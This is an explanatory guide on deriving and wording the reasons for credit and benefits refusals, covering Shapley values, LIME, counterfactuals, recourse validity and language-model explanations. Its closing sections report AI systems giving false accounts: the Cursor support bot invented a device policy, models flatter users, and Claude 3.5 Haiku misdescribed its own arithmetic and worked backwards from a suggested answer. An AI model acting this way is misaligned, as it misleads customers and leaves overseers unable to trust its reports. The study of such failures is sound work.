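Deployers should therefore ask for a contract that gives them a version number and the main factors with every output, notice before any update, and a fixed version that does not change without their agreement. They should also ask how long the developer will keep old versions running. If the developer retires a model after a year, nobody can replay a decision that a consumer challenges in the second year. The deployer should therefore work out the reasons for a decision, and run any replays it needs, while the original version is still available.

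## Deriving the main reasons from a scoring model

A scoring model may take in hundreds of inputs and return one number, while a US adverse action notice normally has room for about four reasons. With a scorecard, the lender can read the reasons off the points table. With an opaque model it has to calculate them, usually in five steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors, such as "late payments" or "card balances".
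2. Choose the reference profile with which to compare the applicant.
3. Compute each factor's attribution, its share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference profile's.
4. Rank the factors by how much they raised her risk, and keep the top two to four.
5. Put those factors into words.

The choices a lender makes when deriving the main reasons can change those reasons, even if the model and the applicant stay the same.

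### Sharing out the score

Explanations of credit scores usually use the *log-odds* of default, because many models add up the effects of their inputs on that scale. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 20% chance of default means odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.4.

Take a model with three factors and a lender that refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. The reference profile has low debts, a steady job and no default. The applicant has high debts, a new job and a stranger's default on her file. The lender can run the model on every mixture of the two:

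| Values taken from the applicant | Log-odds | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference profile) | −3.0 | 5% |
| Debts | −2.6 | 7% |
| New job | −2.8 | 6% |
| Default | −1.5 | 18% |
| Debts and new job | −1.6 | 17% |
| Debts and default | −1.1 | 25% |
| New job and default | −1.3 | 21% |
| All three (the applicant) | −0.1 | 48% |

The gap to explain is 2.9. The default always adds 1.5, but high debts add 0.4 for someone with a steady job and 1.2 for someone with a new one. The debts' share of the gap therefore depends on whether the lender switches them to her values before or after it switches the job.

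The *Shapley value* averages over all the possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among the players. For factor *k* it is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors other than *k*, including the empty set, with |*S*| the number of factors in *S*. *v(S)* is the model's output when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference profile's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*.

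For debts, *S* can be empty or contain the new job, the default, or both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the share is (1/3 × 0.4) + (1/6 × 1.2) + (1/6 × 0.4) + (1/3 × 1.2) = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the new job and 1.5 for the default, and the three shares add up to 2.9. A notice with two reasons would name the default and then the debts. The table also shows that without the default her risk would be 17% and she would pass, so the default was decisive.

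This version, which uses one fixed reference profile, is called *baseline Shapley*. The better-known SHAP method averages over many people's values for the missing factors. With either method, each extra factor doubles the number of mixtures. An exact calculation with twenty factors takes about a million runs of the model, so a lender with hundreds of inputs has to approximate the result or group the inputs.

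### Grouping inputs into factors

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed baseline Shapley for adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* on a neural network with ten inputs, trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. Applicants with a risk above 25% were refused.

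One refused applicant had a risk of 86%. When the researchers treated every input separately, her two largest shares were for the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85) and the total amount past due (1.71). The age of her credit history came third, at 1.57. If a notice had given two reasons, both would have been about late payments. When the researchers combined the three measures of late payment into one factor, its share was 4.48, and the age of her credit history rose to second, at 1.79.

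The three separate shares for late payment add up to 4.55, not 4.48. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) warn in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. A lender therefore has to repeat the calculation with whole groups instead of adding up the output of standard SHAP software.

Grouping also keeps impossible combinations of inputs out of the calculation. If a lender switches inputs one at a time, some combinations might have two accounts 60 days late but none 30 days late. No real applicant has such a record, so the model was not trained on any and its output for them is unreliable. Sudjianto and Burakov keep card balance, credit limit and utilisation together for a similar reason, since utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

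Groups can also be too broad. If a lender combines defaults, late payments and the age of accounts into one factor called "credit history", the applicant has little cause to question that reason because it does not mention the stranger's default.

### Factors that work together

When two factors jointly produce an effect, Shapley values split it equally between them. Shanklin and colleagues show how this can keep an important factor off the notice. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds when they occur together, but nothing when either occurs alone. Late payments add 3 and credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

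The short history and the high utilisation get 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

In the opposite case, either factor is enough to trigger the whole penalty of 4. Correcting only one would not improve the score, because the other would keep the penalty in place. Ranking factors by how much the score would improve if the applicant corrected each one alone therefore fails in this case.

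| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Improvement from correcting it alone, if the penalty needs both | Improvement from correcting it alone, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the second case, ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would leave both off the notice, although correcting them together would add more to the score than anything else. The Shapley value is 2 in both cases, so a lender cannot use it to tell which case applies to the applicant.

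Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement. They argue that the Wells Fargo ranking is right only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. Regulation B does not define the term this way, and its aim of helping consumers correct errors counts against that definition in the first case.

A lender can at least detect the problem by comparing each factor's Shapley value with the improvement from correcting that factor alone. The two are equal if the factor acts independently of the others, as late payments and enquiries do in the table. The short history and the high utilisation each have a Shapley value of 2 in both cases, but correcting either one alone improves the score by 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. A full baseline Shapley calculation already includes the score with each factor replaced on its own, so this check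 needs no additional scores. Where the numbers differ, the lender could treat the interacting pair as one factor, which would receive 4 in both cases and come first. The notice might then cite high card utilisation combined with a short credit history. This is harder in a model with many interactions, and the lender would need a consistent rule for when to pair factors. The problem matters less when the notice has room for every harmful factor, as a notice with four reasons would here.

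### Choosing the reference profile

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly compare applicants with a profile that has the best or nearly the best value for every input. They suggest the median as more reasonable, and also discuss using the nearest profile that would pass. Under Regulation B's official interpretation, a lender can, for example, identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or below the average for all applicants. The lender may also use another method that produces substantially similar results.

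These two benchmarks can produce entirely different reasons. The following scorecard is imaginary and has a pass mark of 150:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 80 | 5 | **35** |
| Card balances | 15 | 40 | 40 | **25** | 25 |
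| Time in job | 10 | 30 | 25 | **20** | 15 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 35 | 60 | 5 | **30** |
| **Total** | **100** | **155** | **205** | **55** | **105** |

Her main reasons are card balances and time in her job if she is compared with people who narrowly passed, but payment history and the age of her oldest account if she is compared with all applicants. Both lists are arithmetically correct, and both follow a method that the interpretation mentions.

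Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison close to the pass mark, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her. The example supports this preference. People who just passed had a payment history almost as weak as hers, so the lender evidently tolerates a history that weak. By the same argument, the profile in the Wells Fargo test was a poor choice, because it used the 75th percentile of each input and had a default risk of 1.6%, far below the 25% limit.

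A lender that compares a refused applicant only with people who just passed still has to choose which of them to use. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested the effect of this choice in a simulation where the riskiest 20% of applicants were refused. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people just inside the pass mark, chosen either at random or because the model treated them most like the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Keeping the same 50 people but replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the data changed it for only about 7%.

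One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of her card limit. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 and card borrowing −0.07, so her borrowing slightly helped her. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, card borrowing contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. They also deliberately built interactions into the simulation, so real lenders may see changes in fewer than 32% of cases.

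Both groups only just passed, so Regulation B's first benchmark alone does not determine her main reason. A lender should therefore decide in advance how to choose the comparison group, record that rule with the model version, and apply it to everyone. Otherwise, it could choose the group after seeing the results and so pick the reason it preferred to give.

### Putting the factors into words

Lenders usually translate factors into standard phrases, known as *reason codes*. The calculation doesn't always determine which phrase is right. For example, a large Shapley value for the card borrowing group could reflect a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

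The lender can look at the underlying values to decide which reason to give. The simulated applicant's credit limit of $30,809 was close to the similar group's average of $29,493, but her balance of $16,229 was about twice theirs. These figures support "balance too high for your credit limit" rather than "credit limit too low."

Some correct results sound absurd. The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her file counted against her when she was compared with the random group. The simulation had made new files less risky than old ones for people who used much of their credit.

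A lender cannot faithfully replace such a reason with a more sensible one, but it can change the model. To avoid absurd reasons, Nair and colleagues recommend *monotonic* models, in which, for example, more late payments can only raise the estimated risk. In their simulation, the monotonic network was slightly more accurate on new data than an unrestricted one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787.

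### LIME, an alternative to Shapley values

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) dates from 2016. It creates many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original application. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation of the decision.

LIME therefore describes how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's data, not how it differs from the score of someone who passed. Nair and colleagues object that this doesn't work for notices when the refused applicant is far from any approved profile, because a straight-line approximation that fits near her may not hold all the way to the pass mark. In the three-factor model above, for example, small changes to her debts would show only how debt affects the score of someone with a new job.

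### Do different methods give the same reasons?

In a 2022 paper on explanation methods, Krishna and colleagues described what they called the "disagreement problem". Günther and colleagues cite this work as evidence that different methods tend to give widely different results for the same decision.

The most detailed test on consumer credit comes from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) built credit models from real credit bureau records, selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. They used nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal.

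Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers checked the answers indirectly. In one test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the match too. In another test, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the model would approve the applicant. They also ran both tests on four inputs chosen at random. The table gives averages for the two complex models, which each used hundreds of inputs.

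| Source of the four inputs | Matching applicants the model approved (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the change (higher is better) | Inputs that two tools had in common, out of four | The same, after grouping inputs into 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harmful effect (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | – | – |

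On these models, LIME did little better than chance, partly because of how the tools ranked the inputs. Two of the three LIME tools ranked them by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could name an input that had helped the applicant. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs the same way and were less reliable than the four in the table. But the ranking rule can't fully explain LIME's results, because the best LIME tool still had 20% of its matches approved, while the worst of the four SHAP tools had 6%.

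LIME was much closer to SHAP on a logistic regression with few inputs, and in the second test it did better on average. The tools also agreed more often on that model. Any two SHAP tools, whichever way they ranked the inputs, shared an average of 2.4 of four inputs, compared with 1.3 on the complex models. This fits Günther and colleagues' view that explanations conflict mainly because the models are complex, not because the methods are bad.

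Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement among the better tools disappears once related inputs count as the same. Their figures support this only for very broad groups of inputs. With 14 categories, two of the better tools still differed on almost two of four reasons. Agreement rose to 3.1 of four when the researchers sorted inputs only by type of loan product, but that gave just four categories, so high overlap was almost inevitable.

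Even if the tools agreed, their reasons could be wrong, because the four best tools all used versions of SHAP and could share its errors. The researchers also had to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, and could not test whether the final wording on a notice would be accurate. Still, their results show that a lender should test its explanation tool on its own model before relying on it, and compare it with at least a random choice of inputs.

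In the second test, even with the better tools, improving all four inputs led to approval for only 13% of applicants, partly because each input had little influence in a model with hundreds of them. So a notice may list the main reasons accurately without showing an applicant how to get approved.

### Correlated inputs and protected traits

An input can have a large attribution even if it adds little to what the lender could learn about an applicant's risk from the rest of her file, because inputs such as high card borrowing, late payments and frequent credit enquiries often occur together. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, card borrowing accounted for 0.42 of the average refused applicant's gap in log-odds. But once the rest of her file was known, her borrowing raised the log-odds of default by only 0.19 on average. The first figure is the relevant one for a notice because it describes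 how the model scored her. The second is more useful to a lender deciding whether it needs the input.

Correlation also lets an input act as a *proxy* for a trait that the lender cannot lawfully consider. Suppose a model counts purchases at certain shops against applicants, and those shops mostly serve one ethnic group. Ethnicity is not an input, so its attribution is zero. A notice that cites the applicant's purchases would be faithful to the model, but it would not reveal that the purchases partly stand in for her ethnicity.

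Removing the suspicious input may not help much. Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested proposals to drop the inputs that contributed most to differences between protected groups and others in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), an earlier paper from the FinRegLab project. The resulting models were not significantly fairer, and they predicted default much less well. Automated searches for models that were both accurate and fair worked better.

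This is probably because other inputs carried much of the same information. Sudjianto and Burakov give the extreme case of two inputs that record the same late payment, so removing either one loses nothing. A lender that deletes the shopping data may still have postcodes and types of bank account that reveal nearly as much.

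## Telling consumers what would have changed the decision

A list of main reasons shows an applicant what counted against her, but not how different her finances would have had to be. A counterfactual explanation does show this, and the Court of Justice has suggested that it may be enough under the GDPR. Wachter and colleagues define it on the assumption that everything else about her would have stayed the same. *Recourse* is narrower, because it has to be a change the applicant can make. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years older" may be a true counterfactual, but it isn't recourse, because she can't change her age.

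### Finding the nearest change

Many different changes could turn a refusal into an approval, and programs usually look for the smallest. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered data *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *x′* is the altered data, *f(x′)* is the model's score for the altered data, *y′* is the score she needs, and *d* is the distance between *x* and *x′*. The weight *λ* sets the size of the penalty for missing *y′*. The program finds the best *x′*, raises *λ* and repeats until the score is close enough to *y′*.

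The distance needs a common scale for pounds, years and numbers of accounts. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d(x, x′)* = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the *median absolute deviation* of factor *k*, is the median of the distances between each person's value and the median value. A change therefore counts as small if people vary a lot on that factor. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few factors, which are easier to explain.

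Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example that is small enough to solve by hand. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times her bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Suppose the median absolute deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for balances:

| Change | New total | Distance |
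|---|---|---|
| Salary up $25,000 | $225,000 | 1.25 |
| Balance up $5,000 | $225,000 | 0.50 |
| Salary up $10,000 and balance up $3,000 | $225,000 | 0.80 |

The nearest change is raising her balance to $30,000. But if balances had a deviation of only $2,000, that change would have a distance of 2.5, and the lender would tell her to earn more instead. Two lenders with the same rule but different customers could therefore give her different advice.

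### True of the model, but not a description of it

Suppose another lender simply refuses anyone with less than $30,000 in the bank. Both lenders can truthfully tell the applicant that a balance of $30,000 would have got her the loan. She can't tell from this that a higher salary would also have worked at one lender and made no difference at the other.

A counterfactual shows an applicant how the result depends on facts about her, but not how the model calculates the result from those facts. Günther and colleagues proved that she may therefore learn nothing from it about how a complex model treats other people.

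Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for the nearest change that would give each student an average predicted grade. At first the search returned impossible answers, such as a race of 0.3 when only 0 and 1 were valid. Once they allowed only valid values, the nearest change for the Black students in their examples included changing their race to white, which showed that the network relied on race. For the white students, only the exam score changed. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race didn't matter, because it covers only some of the facts the result depends on.

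The same limitation can hide the main reason for a refusal. Suppose an applicant lost most of her points because a stranger's default was recorded on her credit file by mistake, but a slightly higher bank balance would still have got her approved. A Shapley ranking would put the default first, while the nearest counterfactual would mention only the balance. Given only the counterfactual, she would start saving and never check her credit file. A lender that offers a counterfactual should therefore give it alongside the principal reasons, not in place of them.

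### From explanation to advice

A true statement about what would have changed a past decision can still be bad advice for the next application. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies several assumptions that people make when they treat such a statement as advice.

One assumption behind these explanations is that an applicant can change one factor without changing the others. If a lender tells her to increase her income, she may take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero. If the model also scores length of employment, which she may not know, the lender could refuse her again.

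Connections between factors can also make the advice too demanding. In Karimi and colleagues' example, people save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise adds $3,000 to the applicant's balance. Her total becomes $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. She therefore needs a salary of $85,000, not the $100,000 given by the counterfactual, which holds her balance fixed.

Wachter and colleagues admit that they treat factors as independent, but point out that this suits one important use, checking for errors in the data. If a lender deletes a stranger's default from an applicant's file, nothing else about the applicant changes.

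Another assumption is that a given change is equally hard for everyone. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he would do better to wait. Someone who needs the loan now and can get a better-paid job quickly might prefer to focus on income. The lender can't know which option suits an applicant without asking about health, family and plans, and few people would want to share those details.

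Lenders can get around this by offering several options. In a study of *GAM Coach* (2023), a tool that lets people explore such options, 41 participants acted as rejected loan applicants. Most chose plans that felt realistic and within their control, and they often saved more than one. But Barocas and colleagues warn that enough options could let someone reconstruct the model, so lenders that want to keep it secret have a reason to offer few.

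The model may also change before the applicant reapplies, since lenders regularly retrain their models. Advice can become outdated even if the model stays the same. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated applicants whose circumstances drifted over time, as incomes do with inflation, while the decision model stayed fixed. Advice failed more often as the drift got stronger, even when it came from methods designed to tolerate uncertainty. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. A lender that won't promise this should at least say that its criteria may change.

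Barocas and colleagues raise two smaller problems. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed longer, so an applicant who stays in her job to qualify could stay too long. Approval might also come with a high interest rate, when she only wants a cheap loan.

### When one true reason is not enough

Advice can also fail when nothing has changed and the stated reason is correct. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal under the federal rules. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, gave the family's assets as the reason and cited the right regulation. But if the family gets its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing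 agency will refuse it again because of the home.

This explanation is faithful about what was enough for a refusal, but not about what the refusal depended on. The family needs an explanation with *recourse validity*, meaning that some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing the request. More precisely, let *C* be the cited facts, except those that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if the system would approve some case that matches the original on every fact outside *C*.

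Arunkumar V defines a *reason* as a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites no fact from some reason, changing the cited facts leaves that reason in place, and the refusal is still guaranteed. Otherwise, the unchanged facts no longer guarantee a refusal, so some new values for the cited facts must lead to approval.

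The family was refused for two reasons with no fact in common, so citing only one doesn't tell them what would have changed the decision. In the salary and balance example, a high enough value for one makes up for the other, so neither fact guarantees a refusal by itself. The two facts together form a single reason, and changing either is enough to change the decision. A single piece of advice is therefore more likely to work when the lender uses a score than when it uses a set of separate rules. Many lenders use both.

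Arunkumar V built simplified versions of seven rule systems. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, and four control access to documents, code repositories and computing resources. A check of every possible combination of facts showed that, in six of the seven systems, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons would not have become approvals if only one of those reasons had been resolved. The exception was a system for code repositories, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

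In public housing, 2,204 of the 2,292 possible refusals had several reasons. These figures count combinations of facts, not real applicants, so they don't show how often applicants are refused for several reasons.

### How well language models did

The study then tested 20 language models, which wrote 141,750 explanations. In the basic test, a model received the rules, the request and the refusal, and wrote two to four sentences for a log. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict as the program on 95% of them.

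On refusals with several reasons, the 11 smallest models gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time, compared with 92% to 99% for five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The rate was 97% for Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, so size was not the only thing that mattered. Letting four downloadable models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%.

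All the groups did worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small models | Small models asked for every reason | Downloadable models with reasoning on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row comes from only 34 refusals, but the values fall steeply in every column. Those refusals are also the hardest to reverse, as an applicant has to change 4.5 facts on average. For US credit notices, the official interpretation of Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender could follow that guidance and still leave out a rule that will block the next application.

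Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did almost nothing to catch these failures. Arunkumar V scored each check by how often it rated an explanation that would reverse the refusal, if the person acted on it, above one that would not, so guessing would score 0.5. A check for whether the explanation named a rule that applied scored 0.93 when there was one reason, but 0.49 when there were several. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person still refused after acting on them.

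Language models used as judges had the same problem when asked whether explanations were correct. Three of them rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, but those ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at picking out the valid ones. The judges did much better when asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, although Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. A deployer using a judge should therefore ask it about the outcome and test it on cases with known answers.

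Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal was an easy improvement. It helped all 14 downloadable models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The commercial models had little room to improve and gained at most five points. The explanations got longer, and most of the small models cited more facts that were not part of any reason. Asking what exactly the person would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models that Arunkumar V tried it on.

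Models also need the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A business that gives a language model only the application and the word "refused" should expect similar problems.

Even these percentages overstate how useful the explanations are, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if *any* change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, including one it never suggests. Arunkumar V also tested the changes that the explanations proposed. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, while 37% to 95% were recourse-valid. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the software extracted the proposed changes, so the 8% to 56% range is less certain than the other figures.

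### Checking advice before giving it

A deployer should work out the reasons from the decision system itself and use the language model only to put them into words. When Arunkumar V gave three small models the full list of reasons, 95% of their explanations on average were recourse-valid. If the system applies written rules, working out the reasons means checking every rule, even after one has produced a refusal. Many programs stop at the first rule that applies, so their logs record only one reason.

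The deployer should next separate out the facts that the person can't change. In the simplified benefit systems, fixed facts such as age or citizenship were enough by themselves to guarantee refusal in 45% of possible refusals with several reasons in food assistance, 70% in student aid and 86% in public housing. The honest advice is then that no change would help, but the study did not test whether language models say so. The deployer still has to disclose the fixed facts as reasons, because they may be wrong and the applicant can dispute them, for example if a default on her record isn't hers.

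Finally, the deployer should test the advice by running it through the complete decision process, along with any side effects the deployer can foresee. If the advice is to find a better-paid job, the test should use the higher income and a length of employment of zero. This test matters even with a full list of reasons. In the housing example, selling the home would bring in cash, which might keep the family's assets above the limit.

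Listing every reason is usually impractical for a scoring model with hundreds of inputs, but a lender can easily test its advice by rerunning the model with the suggested changes. This is worthwhile because FinRegLab found that improving a complex model's main inputs seldom gets an applicant approved. If the changes wouldn't lead to approval, the lender can still give the principal reasons, but it shouldn't present them as a way to get the loan.

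### Does good advice help people game the system?

Businesses worry that people will use precise advice to appear more qualified than they are. A lender that asks for a higher bank balance probably wants applicants to save for months, but an applicant could borrow the money from a relative for a week. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses symptoms to predict whether visitors have Covid. A visitor might pass the check by taking cough drops, but she would be just as infectious. If the hospital promises to pass anyone who follows advice like this, it commits itself to getting cases wrong, but without that promise, visitors may follow the advice and still fail the check.

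They propose recommending only changes that improve the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. In the hospital's case, that would mean recommending vaccination, not cough drops. Any accurate model, including a later version, should predict a better outcome after such a change.

This matters more when many people get the same advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine an employer whose software favours applicants with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the employer advises applicants to be more active there, many will use tools that post trivial updates every day. GitHub activity then no longer predicts skill, so once the employer retrains its model, the people who followed the advice get no credit for it. A degree still counts because people learn something by studying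 for it. In the researchers' experiments, ordinary counterfactual advice often failed after retraining, while advice limited to the causes of the outcome still worked in a wide range of settings.

However, the deployer has to know what causes what. A lender may know that people with high card balances default more often without knowing whether paying off a card makes a particular borrower safer. The objection is weaker for eligibility rules, because meeting the condition is what makes someone eligible. A family that really brings its assets below the limit has not tricked anyone, and if it hides them instead, the remedy is to verify its claims.

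Concern about gaming is therefore a good reason to choose advice carefully, but a poor one for hiding why the system refused someone. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish explanations meant for contesting a decision, which have to reflect the model's actual reasons, from advice, which can be more selective. Security is a harder case. Arunkumar V accepts that a full list of reasons for denying access to a computer system could help an attacker probe its rules, but for benefits decisions recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there is more than one.

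## When a language model explains its own decision

Businesses that use language models to make decisions often have them write the explanations too. In the study of benefits and housing refusals, the decisions followed written rules, so a program could check each explanation against those rules. When a language model makes the decision itself, there are no such rules to check its explanation against.

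### Where the explanation comes from

Suppose a lender refuses a woman's application for an £8,000 loan, and a language model emails her the reasons. The model may have made the decision itself by reading her application and writing "refuse". Or the lender may have used written rules to decide, then given the model the rules, her data and the result to put into words. Or the lender may have connected the model to its inbox and given it only her complaint. The email could be identical in all three cases.

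| Situation | What the model has to work from | How the lender can check the email |
|---|---|---|
| It decided, and explains itself | The application and its own output | Change the application and rerun the model |
| It describes another system's decision, with the rules in view | The rules, her data and the result | Compare the email with the rules |
| It describes a decision without access to the cause | The result, and general knowledge of why lenders refuse people | Compare the email with the record, if one exists |

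When a language model is given the rules behind a decision, explaining the decision is mostly a matter of reading them carefully. Arunkumar V found that between 74% and 97% of explanations, depending on the model, named a rule that applied, although many left out other rules that would also have blocked the request. If a scoring model made the decision, the lender also has to supply the attributions, because nobody can work them out from a score such as 590.

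A language model may explain its own decision without access to what caused it. Suppose a model refuses an applicant credit, and she asks for the reasons a week later. If the lender puts her question to the model in a new conversation, the model has only the text the lender gives it, so it is no better placed to explain the refusal than any other model given the same text.

### The Cursor support bot

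In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, wrote in a correction quoted by NDTV that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company was investigating a bug and that some users were said to have cancelled their subscriptions. According to Asianet Newsable, Truell blamed a recent server change, which was meant to make login sessions more secure but had accidentally ended some of them.

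So nobody had decided to log these customers out, and the bot described a malfunction as a company rule. It can hardly have had information about the cause if the company was still investigating. But its explanation was consistent with everything the customers could see, and even the mention of security was close to the truth. The customers who cancelled over the supposed rule might have waited for a fix if they had known about the bug.

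The company could have caught this email by checking that every policy the bot cited existed. That check would miss an email that cites a real but irrelevant policy. A support bot needs access to the record of what happened and an instruction that, if the record doesn't show the cause, it should reply that the company doesn't know.

### Why a self-explanation can be false

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and runs a new calculation over the text so far for each one. The calculation that leads to "refuse" involves billions of numbers, but only the word itself appears in the text. When the model goes on to write "because your debts are high", it runs further calculations. These can use some of the intermediate results from earlier ones, so the explanation can draw on how the model made its decision, but it doesn't have to.

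Training encourages models to give convincing explanations. Models first learn from human-written text, in which refusal letters usually cite debts, income or credit history. Developers then reward the answers that people or grading programs prefer. The graders have the explanation but usually not the calculation behind the decision, so they tend to reward explanations that sound right. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answers users seem to want. An applicant who asks "Was it my debts?" may get a yes partly because of how she phrased the question.

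The clearest evidence that a language model can misdescribe how it reached an answer comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculations inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the total was in the low nineties, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, but it isn't the one the researchers had traced.

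The same paper traced the model's written reasoning for some harder sums. For one that needed the square root of 0.64, the model's calculation matched the steps it wrote. Another needed the cosine of a large number, which the model could not work out. When the user mentioned getting 4 as the final answer, the model worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine value that would produce it, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. A bank employee who tells the model "this one looks like a refusal to me" before it assesses the file could get the same kind of reasoning.

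The researchers traced a simplified copy of the model rather than the model itself, and they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition example shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not how often this happens in decisions about consumers.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the explanation

Tracing a model's internal computation is slow, so most researchers test self-explanations by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model's explanation includes it.

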